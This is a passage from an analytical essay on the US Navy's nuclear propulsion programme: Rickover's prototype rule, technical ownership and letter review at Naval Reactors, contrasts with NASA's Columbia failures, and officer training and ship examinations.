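Both of Rickover's lists require a land prototype "of the same design as the shipboard plant". Engineers can test such a plant under the sudden power changes a ship will face, and find faults before a crew depends on the design. The table lists the date each land plant first sustained a chain reaction, as given by Duncan, beside the dates the Navy commissioned the ships.

| Lead ship | Type | Prototype first ran | Ship commissioned | Interval |
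|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nautilus* | Submarine | March 1953 | September 1954 | 18 months |
| *Seawolf* | Submarine, sodium-cooled | March 1955 | March 1957 | 24 months |
| *Triton* | Radar submarine, two reactors | August 1958 | November 1959 | 15 months |
| *Enterprise* | Aircraft carrier | October 1958 | November 1961 | 37 months |
| *Tullibee* | Small submarine | December 1959 | November 1960 | 11 months |
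| *Bainbridge* | Surface escort | March 1962 | October 1962 | 6 months |
| *Narwhal* | Submarine, natural circulation | September 1965 | July 1969 | 46 months |
| *Ohio* | Ballistic missile submarine | December 1978 | November 1981 | 35 months |

A submarine or cruiser takes years to build, so in most of these cases the shipyard had laid the keel before the prototype ran. The prototype could show that a plant was unfit for sea, but by then the Navy had spent much of the money on the ship. *Bainbridge* had only six months between the two dates. *Seawolf* had two years, one of the longer intervals in the 1950s, but her prototype still revealed problems too late to change the plant installed in her.

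Many ships had no prototype of their own. Hewlett and Duncan note that the Navy built the Skate class, which followed *Nautilus* and *Seawolf*, without one. Duncan's list, which runs to 1985, has no land plant for the S5W, the reactor used in the Skipjack, Thresher and Sturgeon attack submarines and the first 41 ballistic missile submarines. The S5W went into 97 submarines, not counting the two that sank. The list also has no land plant for the Los Angeles class, for which Congress had funded 48 submarines by 1985.

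The dates and types suggest a looser rule than the one Rickover gave Congress. A new kind of plant got its own prototype, but a plant developed from an earlier water-cooled design could go to sea based on calculations, component tests and experience with its predecessors. This is still a demanding standard. The programme still runs a prototype plant in New York State, where it tests new designs and technologies under typical operating conditions before the fleet receives them.

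### Nautilus in under seven years

Naval Reactors' conservatism did not stop it from working quickly or using unfamiliar technology. *Nautilus* was under way less than seven years after Rickover's branch opened, and her reactor used materials that American industry could hardly produce when the project began.

Zirconium was the most important of them. It absorbs few neutrons, so a core built with it needs less uranium, which was scarce at the time. In 1948 the only American producer of high-purity zirconium bar made a little more than 86 pounds and charged between $135 and $235 a pound. Rickover chose the metal anyway, expecting the price to drop once production grew. He thought the Commission's New York office, which was responsible for buying it, was moving too slowly, and in May 1950 he got authority to buy zirconium himself. In July he approved a plant at the Bettis laboratory that could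 make 3,000 pounds a month, and it was running a little more than twelve weeks later.

The 1982 list requires "materials proven by experience", but in 1950 nobody had such experience with zirconium, and Rickover's staff had to create it. They organised studies of the metal's ores, refining, corrosion and machining, set standards for each batch, and published the results in a handbook. Hewlett and Duncan describe zirconium picking up impurities during processing and losing its resistance to corrosion, and by the spring of 1951 Bettis seemed little closer to making fuel elements reliably than a year earlier.

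The project also changed the control rods late. Argonne National Laboratory, which shared the design work with Bettis, had chosen an alloy of silver and cadmium. In late 1952, with the prototype almost complete, the project switched to hafnium, which absorbs neutrons well and was a by-product of refining zirconium, a related metal. Rickover told Congress in 1979 that he had several times stopped work to redesign or rebuild equipment, regardless of the effect on costs and schedules.

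The project saved time mainly by overlapping its stages. The Navy laid the keel of *Nautilus* in June 1952, nine months before the prototype in Idaho first ran. If the prototype had failed, the Navy would have had a hull without an engine. Rickover accepted that large risk to money and reputation. The risk to the crew was much smaller, because the prototype had been running for 22 months before the submarine sailed on nuclear power.

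The prototype was also run under conditions nobody would have wanted at sea. According to Idaho National Laboratory, it ran well for the first 60 hours of a simulated Atlantic crossing. Then a condenser tube began to leak, instruments picked up radiation nearby, and a steam generator developed small leaks. The Westinghouse engineers argued over whether to shut down. The crew cut the power to half, restored the water level, repaired what they could and finished the crossing in 96 hours. An operator who put caution first would have stopped the test. By continuing, the crew learned how the plant behaved with several faults at once, in the Idaho desert, where they could walk away from it.

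*Nautilus* therefore fits the rule better than *Seawolf*, even though her project was more hurried than most and used newer materials. Her builders shortened the schedule by doing work in parallel at financial risk, but they still ran the full-scale test before the voyage.

### Later innovations

The programme kept adopting new technology after it had a working reactor, including natural circulation. Hot water leaving a core is lighter than the cooler water returning to it, so with the right layout the water flows on its own and the crew can switch off the noisy pumps. A submarine's rolling and pitching could disturb a flow driven only by density differences, so the Navy floated its prototype in a basin in Idaho, inside a section of hull that operators could rock. *Narwhal* was the first submarine with the system, though she still needed pumps at high speed.

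Cores have lasted longer with each generation. According to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, the first submarine core could drive its ship about 62,000 miles, and present cores can drive a ship more than a million. The Columbia-class cores should last more than 40 years, compared with 33 years for the Virginia class.

The Navy cannot fully prove these cores by test before the fleet depends on them, because some properties may take a ship's lifetime to appear. It commissioned the first Virginia-class submarine in October 2004, so no core of that class will reach the end of its planned life before 2037, and the Navy will have built dozens of the submarines by then. Engineers have to infer how the fuel will behave in its fourth decade from accelerated tests and from used fuel, which a naval facility in Idaho cuts up and examines. That evidence may be excellent, but it does not come from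 running a full-scale core for its whole planned life.

The Columbia class will also have electric drive. In most nuclear submarines the steam turbines turn the propeller through reduction gears, which make noise. With electric drive the turbines only generate electricity, and a motor turns the propeller. The Navy tried electric drive in *Tullibee* and again in *Glenard P. Lipscomb*, commissioned in 1974, and built only one submarine of each design. The programme reports that it developed and tested the technology for the new core and drive over several decades. Half a century between the second trial and general use does look slow.

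### What the caution cost

Rickover told the subcommittee that he had often reviewed proposals for "smaller, lighter, and cheaper reactors" and turned them down. Every one, he said, sacrificed sound engineering for better performance on paper. He believed that contractors eager for business promised results they could not deliver. He did not name the proposals or describe their specific faults, so readers cannot check his judgment from his testimony.

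Critics of this caution include Norman Polmar, a naval analyst and co-author of a biography of Rickover, who has argued that it gave the Navy slower submarines and kept it from trying new ideas. The S5W reactor is the best evidence for this view. The Navy put the same plant into submarines for well over a decade while the submarines grew, which made them slower. By published estimates, the Sturgeon class was several knots slower than the smaller Skipjack class. Trimming a few tons from a submarine adds almost no speed, but doubling its power without enlarging it would make it about 26 percent faster. Critics wanted more power from the same space, as the Soviet Navy got from its liquid-metal reactors, and the shielding example does not address this criticism.

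A defender can reply that a common plant made the fleet safer and easier to run. Rickover told Congress that his staff fed the lessons from each reactor into the manuals for all of them, and 97 submarines with one type of reactor produce many lessons. But those submarines would also share any hidden flaw. The programme also valued speed, and gave the Los Angeles class a new and much more powerful plant that recovered the speed the Sturgeon class had lost.

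The other complaint was about cost. Hewlett and Duncan mention Rickover's long fight with the Department of Defense over nuclear power for surface ships, and his bitter dispute with Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, over the use of systems analysis in such decisions. They end their account in 1962 and leave both disputes to later historians. The Navy eventually built nine nuclear-powered cruisers, including those it first classed as frigates, and retired them all in the 1990s. They cost more and were harder to operate than similar oil-burning ships. Conservative design was not necessarily the reason, because any nuclear ship needs shielding, specialist crews and expensive fuel. By contrast, the programme says it expects to save more than $40 billion on the Columbia class, which it connects with the ships' longer life.

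Rejecting lighter reactors probably made US submarines slower, but nobody can say by how much. After *Seawolf* the US Navy never took one of the lighter designs to sea, so they were never tested against the problems, such as leaks, that appear in operation. Rickover's best evidence that bold designs disappoint was *Seawolf*, which he had built himself.

### Calculated risks and a nuclear battleship

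The programme's present leaders describe their attitude to risk differently. The core values that the programme printed in 2026 include "accept calculated risks where practical". Rickover might have agreed with "calculated", since he took several such risks with *Nautilus*. But in his 1979 statement he put the worst credible case ahead of any estimate of probabilities, and people with a deadline can interpret "where practical" loosely. A slogan is weak evidence about engineering. A plant that went to sea with narrower margins or less testing would be stronger evidence, but no such plant is publicly known.

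A larger test may come from the Navy's surface fleet. In May 2026 the Navy announced in its long-term shipbuilding plan that the planned Trump-class battleships would have nuclear propulsion, 45eNord.ca reported. They would be the first American nuclear-powered surface warships other than carriers since the Navy retired its nuclear cruisers. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Chief of Naval Operations, told a House committee that giving up such ships had been one of the Navy's greatest mistakes. He pointed to the Persian Gulf, where Iranian attacks had disrupted fuel supplies to conventional warships.

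In January Caudle had said nearly the opposite, telling reporters that nuclear power would delay the ship past the date the Navy needed it. In April John Phelan, then Secretary of the Navy, also called nuclear propulsion unlikely, citing cost, complexity and the tight schedule. He lost his job two days later, and some reports linked his dismissal to disagreements over the battleships and other matters. The Navy plans to order the first ship no earlier than fiscal year 2028 and to put it into service no earlier than 2036, at an estimated cost of about $17 billion.

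The choice of reactor follows the old rule closely. Caudle said the ship would use the A1B, the plant already at sea in the carrier *Gerald R. Ford*, which the Navy commissioned in 2017. He described the hull and the laser weapons as the new elements. Reusing the plant avoids the riskiest part of the work, so trouble is more likely to come from the schedule and the shipyards. The yards that build nuclear submarines are already struggling to deliver the Columbia and Virginia classes on time. The battleship would displace about 35,000 tons, roughly a third as much as the carrier, so engineers would still have to fit a carrier's reactor plant into a much smaller ship and show that it can withstand battle shock there.

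## Technical ownership: who decides and who answers

A rule that calls for wide margins still requires someone to decide how wide they should be. Naval Reactors makes that decision itself, and also judges whether a prototype has run long enough and whether a plant based on an older one can go to sea without its own prototype. Its technical ownership combines the knowledge to judge a design, the authority to approve or reject it, and the responsibility of particular people for the plant from the first drawings to disposal.

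Neither regulation nor ordinary purchasing gives one office the technical knowledge, the authority to decide and the responsibility for the result. The NRC has engineers who can judge a civilian reactor and the authority to refuse it a licence, but the power company chooses and runs the plant and has primary responsibility for its safety. A government office that buys a finished product can accept or reject it and has to live with the result, but when something goes wrong, it has to ask the contractor's engineers, who know why the product works as it does.

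Naval Reactors also buys most of what it uses. Companies run its laboratories, make its components and build the ships. It differs in how much it knows about what it buys. Admiral Frank Bowman, director from 1996 to 2004, told the House Science Committee in October 2003 that keeping much of the expertise inside the government office lets it be a "highly informed and demanding customer" (*Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*).

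### Headquarters and its representatives

NASA (2003) is one of the fullest public accounts of how the office works. It came out of an exchange that NASA and the Navy began in August 2002 to compare their safety practices. The report relies on briefings from the programme, whose head of reactor safety signed for its accuracy, so it is good evidence of how Naval Reactors intends to work but less so of how it works under pressure.

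In 2003 Naval Reactors headquarters had about 380 people, 300 of them engineers. Twenty-five section heads reported to the director, usually with only two levels of engineers below them. Each section covered a technical subject, such as valves or reactor physics, or a class of ship. All the managers, including the head of public communications, had technical training in nuclear engineering or a related field.

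Another 240 people worked in field offices, with about 70 at each laboratory and between 6 and 20 at each shipyard. They belonged to headquarters, not to the site where they were stationed. The head of a field office usually came from headquarters and often returned to a senior job there, so he had little reason to take the shipyard's side.

The field heads spoke privately with the director at least every two weeks and wrote to him just as often. The general managers of the main contractors also wrote every two weeks, and captains of nuclear ships wrote every three months, or monthly during maintenance. The director could therefore hear about the same fault from several people. A shipyard manager who wanted to play down a cracked weld had to assume that the Navy's representative would mention it in the next letter.

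Contractors operate the government-owned Bettis and Knolls laboratories. In 2003 they received their costs plus a fixed fee, with no bonuses, so they earned nothing extra by finishing early. At the time, a different company ran each laboratory, and one laboratory led the design of each new plant while the other reviewed its work. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program now lists a single contractor, Fluor Marine Propulsion, for both laboratories, so the designers and reviewers have the same employer.

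Ownership also depends on people staying long enough to see the results of their decisions. Bowman testified that his section heads had spent an average of more than 25 years in the programme, and that a junior engineer who helped design a component could expect to be in charge of it years later. According to NASA, the director's eight-year term is the longest set by law for any US military post. A director who serves that long is more likely to face the consequences of approving a doubtful repair than an officer who expects to move on in two years and leave them to a successor.

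Rickover wanted a position in both the Navy and the Energy Department because an office in the Energy Department alone could design a reactor but would have no say in how sailors ran it. In *Statement of Admiral Frank L. Bowman* (2000), Bowman told senators that he had direct access to both Secretaries. Both must agree to shorten the director's term, so a Navy Secretary impatient about a delayed ship cannot remove the director alone.

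### One question, from a shipyard to headquarters and back

The exchange with NASA produced a detailed description of how the office settles technical questions. Suppose workers overhauling a submarine find a valve in the primary system more worn than expected, and the shipyard asks whether it can stay in service.

Engineers at one of the laboratories study the valve and write a recommendation. They are not allowed to ask headquarters beforehand what answer it wants, because the laboratory has to be responsible for its own advice. Specialists in every related field review the draft. If one of them disagrees, the recommendation must include the objection and explain why the engineers did not follow it. A copy goes to the other laboratory.

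At headquarters the letter goes to the "cognizant engineer", the person in charge of that kind of valve, who may be fairly junior. This engineer collects comments, decides on an answer and writes the reply. Copies, known as "tissues", then go to everyone who has to agree. For a valve, that would include the sections for components and fluid systems, the project officer for the ship, and perhaps the specialists in materials and reactor safety. Each reviewer has to be satisfied that the answer is right in their own field and makes sense as a whole. People who receive a copy only for information can ask to join the list of those who must agree.

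A pink copy of the letter goes to the director at the same time, a practice Rickover began in July 1949. The director can hold any letter until its author explains it. If the reviewers cannot agree, their section heads try to settle the matter. If that fails, those who object write a dissent, and the director hears both sides, then decides or asks for more analysis. Bowman said he gave the minority view the same weight as the majority's.

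The answer goes back to the laboratory and the shipyard as a formal letter, and under the 2003 rules nobody could authorize work by email. If the answer would substantially change what operators do, officers with recent experience at sea review it first. The engineers who receive the letter are expected to object if they see a technical mistake. Urgent repairs follow a faster route but still require written records and the same reviews.

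This is a lot of work for one valve, but it lets an engineer who has the same problem twenty years later find out what the office decided and why. The Navy does not publish how often engineers dissent or how often the director sides with them, so outsiders cannot tell how freely engineers use the process.

### Review from outside

The reactor safety section at headquarters has no special veto. Its head isn't responsible for any component or system, and so has less reason to trade safety against cost. The section reviews other engineers' proposals, runs the safety analyses and tracks problems in civilian plants. The engineer who wrote the letter about the valve remains responsible for the valve's safety, even if the safety section agreed with the letter.

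People outside the programme review each new plant design. Naval Reactors analyses in a classified report what would happen if the reactor produced too much power or lost its cooling, using cases from its own experience and from NRC guidance for civilian plants. The NRC's staff examine the report, as does the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts that has advised on civilian reactor safety since the 1950s.

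The committee's review requires the designers to defend their work before people who do not report to the director. But the reviewers can only advise, since a naval reactor needs no NRC licence. Because the safety reports are classified, the public cannot compare the committee's advice with what the director did about it. The review also takes place when a design is new, while much of the office's work is making decisions about plants already at sea.

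### Rickover on responsibility and facing facts

These arrangements follow Rickover's doctrine, which he set out in a September 1979 article in a government magazine for federal managers. Yang reprints the article in *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors*. Rickover began by arguing that people should treat a job as their own and expect to stay in it indefinitely. Someone who sees it as a step to the next post, he wrote, will neglect its long-term effects, and the staff will notice and stop caring too.

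He then argued that every project needs one person who answers for all of it. Dividing the work among committees or layers of managers was no substitute, because "shared responsibility means that no one is responsible". In another passage, which the programme still prints, he wrote of responsibility, "You may delegate it, but it is still with you."

This seems to conflict with a process in which a dozen people may have to agree to a letter. If the valve fails, each of them could say that the others approved it too. The office's answer is that the author remains responsible for the whole decision, and each reviewer is also responsible for having accepted it. That works only if managers actually hold the author to account, because otherwise everyone who signed can avoid blame.

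Rickover recognized a further risk of ownership. Managers who have spent years on a project become attached to it and hope it will work out, even when the evidence suggests otherwise. His remedy, which he called facing the facts, required the person in charge to make the necessary changes whatever the cost and delay, and to be ready, figuratively, to "kill his own child". He had done this with the sodium plant in *Seawolf*. The article also recommends an independent check on everyone's work, because even the most dedicated people make mistakes.

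### What NASA lacked

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart while returning to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The accident interrupted the exchange between NASA and the Navy, and brought it much wider attention. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gave NASA's organization as much of the blame as the foam. It held up as models Naval Reactors, the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, and the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit company that checks rockets for the US Air Force.

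By the Board's account, NASA was weak in every part of ownership. It lost much of its technical knowledge after 1996, when it gave most shuttle work to a single contractor, cut the number of mandatory inspections by more than half and left less experienced people to supervise. During *Columbia*'s last flight, engineers new to the job used a computer model to estimate the damage from a foam strike. The foam was 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for, and nobody consulted the more experienced team that had run the model before.

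The shuttle programme's managers held technical authority and were also responsible for cost and schedule. They could waive the programme's technical requirements, and had done so for 3,233 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. Stephen Turcotte, a rear admiral on the Board, said that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins", according to Warwick's article in FlightGlobal.

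Responsibility was unclear as well. Foam had struck shuttles so often over 22 years that managers treated it as a maintenance problem. When engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, managers refused, which left the engineers to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the evidence they needed. Other engineers shared their fears by email but did not send them to the managers in charge of the flight. The safety staff, whose offices depended largely on the shuttle programme for money, hardly spoke up. The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that Harold Gehman, the retired Navy admiral who chaired the Board, told Congress that the safety organization was perfect on paper but that, on closer inspection, "you don't find any 'there' there".

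The Board also contrasted Naval Reactors' formal letters with NASA's presentation slides. One slide on *Columbia*'s damage had a reassuring title, and only its last lines showed that the foam was far larger than anything in the test data. A cognizant engineer at Naval Reactors who received that analysis as a letter would have had to write a reply and get other specialists to agree to it. They might still have reached the wrong answer, but more people would have had a reason to read the whole analysis.

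### What the Board recommended and what Bowman described

The Board recommended that NASA create an independent engineering authority to own all technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

The Board was right that Naval Reactors is separate from the Navy officials who manage the construction of submarines and carriers, and that those officials cannot overrule it on the reactor. But Naval Reactors manages the money and schedule for the reactor plant as well as the engineering. NASA's team regarded this as a protection, because it kept outside pressure on budgets and deadlines away from safety decisions. Bowman said his staff dealt with the conflict between these responsibilities by first working out which solutions were technically acceptable, and only then choosing one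 that suited the budget and schedule. If none did, they asked for more time or money.

The Board's proposal protects safety by keeping engineers away from cost decisions, so that cost cannot influence them. Naval Reactors lets engineers control cost and relies on them to put safety first, which takes strong habits and a director who enforces them. An organization that copied Naval Reactors' combined powers without its habits would end up close to what NASA already had.

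Bowman objected even more clearly to relying on a separate safety department. He told the committee that safety should be "mainstreamed", meaning that everyone is responsible for it in their daily work. He said that as the Navy's head of personnel he had once startled a meeting of equal opportunity staff by telling them he planned to put them out of their jobs, because a good organization would not need specialists to remind managers to do what was right. He still kept a small safety section, partly as a last check that his engineers were not getting used to danger. He said his programme had no "magic formula" and declined to tell NASA what to do.

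The Board chose its models because they had good records, so its comparison could not show how many organizations with similar structures had failed. The Aerospace Corporation complicates the case for ownership, since it checks rockets that other companies design and build. The Board reported that 2.9 percent of the launches Aerospace verified failed, compared with 14.6 percent of commercial launches. The rockets and payloads differed, so independent checking may explain only part of the gap. But the figures suggest that an expert outside reviewer can do a good deal to prevent failures without owning the design.

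### Can another organization copy it?

Bowman endorsed Rickover's warning against copying a single part of the programme. The programme's circumstances are also unusual. By 2003 Naval Reactors had spent 55 years on one kind of machine for one customer, with three main contractors and 30 to 35 critical suppliers, many of which depended on the Navy for much of their business. NASA had several large missions, and its budgets and goals kept changing. The Board pointed out that investigators of the 1986 *Challenger* accident had also called for an independent safety office, and that NASA had set one up without giving it real authority.

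The best counterexample is the Navy's own SUBSAFE programme, which protects submarines against flooding and, according to the Board, took some of its ideas from Naval Reactors. Separate groups manage the submarine programme, set the technical requirements and check that the shipyards have met them. SUBSAFE copies only part of the model, because it does not design the submarines or have a director with an eight-year term. Since it began in 1963, the Navy has not lost a submarine certified under it (*Scorpion* had not been certified). This suggests that part of the model can work elsewhere, at least in a service that already has the nuclear programme's officers and shipyards.

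### Concentrated power and the directors after Rickover

The foreword to Duncan's history, though written by an admirer, harshly describes how Rickover used his power. It says that fear was one of his tools, that his interviews with young officers were exercises in personal dominance, and that shipyard workers called his representatives "Rickover's spies". It also says that he removed each possible successor as soon as he identified one, and ignored his own failing powers. He stayed until he was 82, when a Navy Secretary half his age forced him out.

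An office with this much control can also escape criticism. The director approves the designs, chooses the people and settles their disagreements, so an engineer who thinks the director is wrong has to appeal to the director. Bowman testified that nobody feared reprisal for dissenting, but he was describing his own subordinates. The rule that both Secretaries must agree to shorten the director's term also protects a bad director. Rickover was strict with contractors but not entirely independent of them. In 1985 the Navy censured him for accepting gifts worth about $67,000 from General Dynamics, the owner of the Electric Boat shipyard. Nobody showed that the gifts affected his decisions, but the case came to light only after he left office.

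The claim that the system depended on Rickover himself is easier to test, because seven admirals have held the post since 1982: Kinnaird McKee, Bruce DeMars, Bowman, Kirkland Donald, John Richardson, James Caldwell and Bill Houston. Four of the first six served about eight years, but McKee served less than seven, and Richardson left in 2015, after less than three, to become Chief of Naval Operations. Long terms are therefore a strong custom but are not guaranteed.

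Most of the accident-free record comes from the years under Rickover's successors. NASA gave the total as 5,400 reactor-years in 2003, when the programme had 103 reactors. It had at least about 100 throughout the previous two decades, which adds up to 2,100 reactor-years or more. Adding the 2,200 since 2003 gives at least 4,300 under his successors, out of 7,600 in total. If the accident rate had risen to one in 500 reactor-years after he left, the chance of no accidents since then would be about one in 5,000. The record therefore rules out a collapse in safety, but not a slow decline.

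But Rickover's influence lasted much longer than his time in office. He had personally chosen the officers and headquarters staff who joined before 1982, including McKee, DeMars, Bowman, Donald and many of the section heads whose long service Bowman praised in 2003. Houston, who took over in 2024, joined the Navy in 1990. Few of the people Rickover chose can still have been at work in the last ten years, and that period covers about 1,000 reactor-years. By the rule of three, this excludes only accident rates above about one per 330 reactor-years.

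## Training, examination and the reporting of mistakes

Naval Reactors decides how a plant should work, but sailors run it, many of them in their early twenties and far from headquarters. In 1979 Rickover told Congress he considered training at least as important as any other element of his programme. Operator training took up most of his statement, filling 84 of about 112 pages in *1979 Rickover Testimony*, an outline by the Naval Reactors Historical Association.

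### From selection to command

Rickover personally controlled the selection of officers. A candidate needed college courses in mathematics and science, and then had four interviews in Washington. According to Duncan, senior engineers conducted three of them, each lasting about twenty minutes, to test what the candidate knew and how hard he was willing to work. Rickover conducted the last one to see whether the candidate could answer an unexpected question directly. When he asked about poor grades, the answer "No excuse, sir" set off a tirade because it explained nothing, and the candidate would have done better to admit to laziness.

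Senior officers kept asking Rickover to set academic standards and accept everyone who met them. He replied that the interviews caught people whose good grades hid weak ability, and also people who could pass the course but whom he would not trust with a reactor at sea. He sometimes accepted a candidate his engineers would have rejected, or the reverse. No one has publicly compared those choices with how the officers later performed.

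Enlisted volunteers rarely met Rickover. In 1979 they needed a high-school diploma, at least a C in a year of algebra, good scores on aptitude tests and a clean record. Even frequent traffic offences could rule someone out.

Training has changed little since then. According to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, enlisted recruits learn a technical trade before attending Nuclear Power School in Charleston, where officers and enlisted sailors each spend 24 weeks. They study thermodynamics, reactor principles and the basics of radiation, at first-year college level for enlisted sailors and graduate level for officers.

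According to Rickover's 1979 statement, the school packed about 700 classroom hours into six months, with weekly quizzes, a two-hour examination about every ten days and a four-hour final. Students wrote essays and definitions and worked through calculations, with no multiple-choice or true-or-false questions. Another instructor took each examination first as a trial. Students with below-average grades had to sign in whenever they studied, so that staff could compare their hours with their results. New instructors took the course they were about to teach, passed an oral board, and sat a written examination every year afterwards.

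Students spend the next 24 weeks at a working reactor, either on a moored training ship at Charleston or at the land prototype in New York. In 1979, when this stage lasted 26 weeks, students spent the first five mostly in classrooms and then moved gradually into the plant. They stood watches (shifts at a particular post) under an instructor until they passed written and oral examinations, then without one until their class left.

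Rickover insisted on training students on a real reactor because a mistake on a simulator has no consequences. The instructor moves the switch back and the lesson goes on, and Rickover feared that students would expect the same at sea.

Everyone who qualifies ashore must qualify again on their ship's own plant before standing watch at sea. In Duncan's account, officers returned to Washington after two or three years of sea duty for a written and oral examination. Those who passed were qualified to head a ship's engineering department, and those who failed moved to another part of the Navy. Officers about to take command studied and were examined at headquarters for another three months. Captains of nuclear submarines and cruisers had all qualified as engineers first. Carrier captains were the exception because they had to be aviators, and they went through the school and a prototype later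 in their careers.

In Duncan's time, about one officer in ten failed the initial training, mostly for academic reasons. Rickover personally approved every dismissal after checking what the staff had done to help.

### Knowing why

Rickover said that an operator at Nuclear Power School learns basic principles "so that he knows not only what he is doing, but why". In the same statement, he still required strict compliance with written instructions, both for normal operation and for casualties, the Navy's word for equipment failures and emergencies. An operator who knows the reasons is better able to tell which procedure applies, notice when a step has not had its intended effect, and see what the person at the next panel needs.

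Duncan mentions a drill for a sudden reactor shutdown while the submarine is submerged. The Navy does not publish its emergency procedures, so the table below gives a simplified version of the procedure for such a shutdown, based on how these plants work and on what former submariners have written. In this example, a faulty instrument makes the control rods drop while the submarine is running deep.

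| Watchstander | What they do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor operator | Reports the shutdown, and checks that the rods are fully in and coolant is still flowing | Fission has stopped but decay heat has not, and moving water has to carry it away |
| Throttleman | Closes the main throttles | The turbines would go on drawing heat that the core no longer replaces, and colder, denser water makes it easier for the chain reaction to restart |
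| Electrical operator | Shifts the ship's supply to the battery and switches off whatever the crew can do without | The generators use the same steam, and the battery has to last until the reactor is running again |
| Engineering officer of the watch | Supervises the other three, informs the control room and sends people to find the cause | A restart is safe only if the crew knows that the fault was in the instrument and not in the reactor |
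| Officer of the deck, in the control room | Uses the remaining speed to bring the boat shallower | The boat's fins give lift only while water flows past them, and a heavy boat without speed sinks |

Some of these actions conflict. The officer of the deck wants to keep moving, but the throttleman has just cut off the steam to the main turbines. Cutting it off is usually right, because the crew can restart the reactor in a few minutes. If the boat is also flooding, however, using the heat left in the plant may be the quickest way to reach the surface, which is why Naval Reactors relaxed its rule on steam after the loss of *Thresher*.

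A throttleman who has memorized only "close the throttles" cannot tell that the situation has changed. Even if he can, he should not act alone, because he does not know how deep or how heavy the boat is. The officer of the deck knows that, but may not know how much heat is left. The two have to exchange these facts within seconds, through the engineering officer of the watch. That is one reason the Navy makes operators give and repeat orders in fixed wording. Duncan reports that Rickover warned a group of captains against slang and private jargon, because crews who misunderstand each other have accidents.

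### A ship's examination

Rickover did not expect this knowledge to last. Duncan's summary of his talk to the same captains includes the line "Men do not stay trained". In one example, Rickover described an officer on a ship in port who had broken procedure by letting a man off watch as a kindness. Rickover's representative had found out, but the ship's own captain had not.

In the early years, headquarters staff questioned the crews and aimed to examine every ship in service every two years. By 1964 the fleet was becoming too large for them to do this. Rickover reluctantly gave the job to boards of nuclear-trained officers from the fleet, but he chose every member and received every report. Five boards, three in the Atlantic and two in the Pacific, examined each ship at least once a year. Most ships had about six months' notice, though a ship with a poor record might get 48 hours.

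Duncan describes one of these examinations aboard a submarine that carried Polaris nuclear missiles. The board consisted of a captain who had commanded a submarine and three lieutenant commanders who had been ships' engineers. It spent the first four hours on the ship's records, asking officers and petty officers what they had done about a problem and why.

The drills began after lunch and went on into the night. Of the four examiners, one usually stood near the engineering officer of the watch, two watched other posts, and one moved around. They had synchronized their watches, and they recorded what each person did and when. They gave no orders, answered no questions and operated no equipment. The captain remained responsible for the ship and could stop any drill that was going badly. Between drills the senior examiner crawled through the lowest compartments with a flashlight. A young officer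 from the ship followed, taking notes and learning how to inspect.

During the oral questions that followed, an examiner would describe the state of the plant and an unusual reading to an enlisted sailor and ask what he would do. The senior examiner questioned two young officers on the theory behind the plant, and they had to derive mathematical answers.

The board graded the ship on operations, administration, radiation control and chemistry, the condition of equipment, cleanliness and stowage, and level of knowledge, and then gave it an overall mark. Members who disagreed had to argue until one side persuaded the other, because a member outnumbered three to one might have been standing where they could see something the others could not. For each drill, the members used their notes to work out who had known what, and when. They did not mark down a sailor who had acted correctly on the information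 he had, even if another action would have suited the situation better.

The board finished well after midnight. The senior examiner first discussed individual weaknesses privately with the captain and the squadron commander. The whole board then went through the ship's faults with all its nuclear-trained officers.

A few weeks later Rickover received a summary that compared each grade with the one from the previous examination. If any grade had fallen, the captain had to write to him, explaining why and committing to specific corrections. Rickover did not accept promises to try harder. He also telephoned captains with several below-average grades and attacked their ability and character.

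Duncan's account covers one examination, so it cannot show how strict the others were. He adds that ships rarely scored above average in every category. This may reflect strict grading, but with six categories, few ships would achieve that even under lenient graders.

### How reports of mistakes travel

Between examinations, Naval Reactors depends on crews to report problems on their own ships. In 1979 Rickover described a formal system for promptly reporting problems with design, materials, people or procedures to him, along with proposed corrections. A worn part might lead engineers to change the design, and an operator's mistake might lead them to reword a procedure or change a lesson at the school. Captains also had to summarize their crews' training in their regular letters to Rickover.

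Rickover told the subcommittee that some mistakes were inevitable. He considered people God's finest creation, and since even they fell ill, he saw no reason to expect them to build perfect machines. According to Duncan, he was suspicious when a field representative's letter reported no problems, because the writer might not have been looking for them.

Rickover also punished bad results severely, which gave people a reason to hide them. The US aviation reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976, instead removes names from reports and offers pilots limited protection from penalties, on the theory that people will admit mistakes only if they can do so safely. Naval Reactors relies more on the risk of getting caught, since its representatives, the examining boards and the ship's superiors may all find the same fault. It also asks for reports of small faults, which makes reporting a routine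 duty.

Collecting reports does not guarantee that anyone will connect them. Duncan describes a series of minor problems at one site, each known to somebody. An investigation found that the site's manager could no longer handle the work, and neither the site representatives nor the engineers in Washington had noticed.

The programme also trains its people on other organizations' accidents. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in 2003 that Naval Reactors had taught the lessons of the *Challenger* disaster to more than 5,000 of its people since 1996.

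Constant training takes a lot of staff, as the owners of Three Mile Island found when they reorganized after the accident. Philip Clark, who ran the new operating company, had spent 25 years in the naval programme. In a 1984 article that ANS Nuclear Cafe reprinted in *Looking back at coverage of TMI* (2022), he wrote that about 320 people worked on the undamaged reactor before the accident and more than 900 afterwards. Each shift's crew grew from 11 to 23, and operators worked in a rotation of six shifts to leave time for training. Rickover assessed the company in 1983 and judged it fit to run the reactor. "Relentless training" was one of the seven principles he listed for it.

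### Central control and local judgment

The shutdown drill is a small example of Perrow's dilemma between strict central control and leaving operators free to improvise. Engineers at headquarters have decided nearly every step in advance, but only the crew knows that the boat is flooding.

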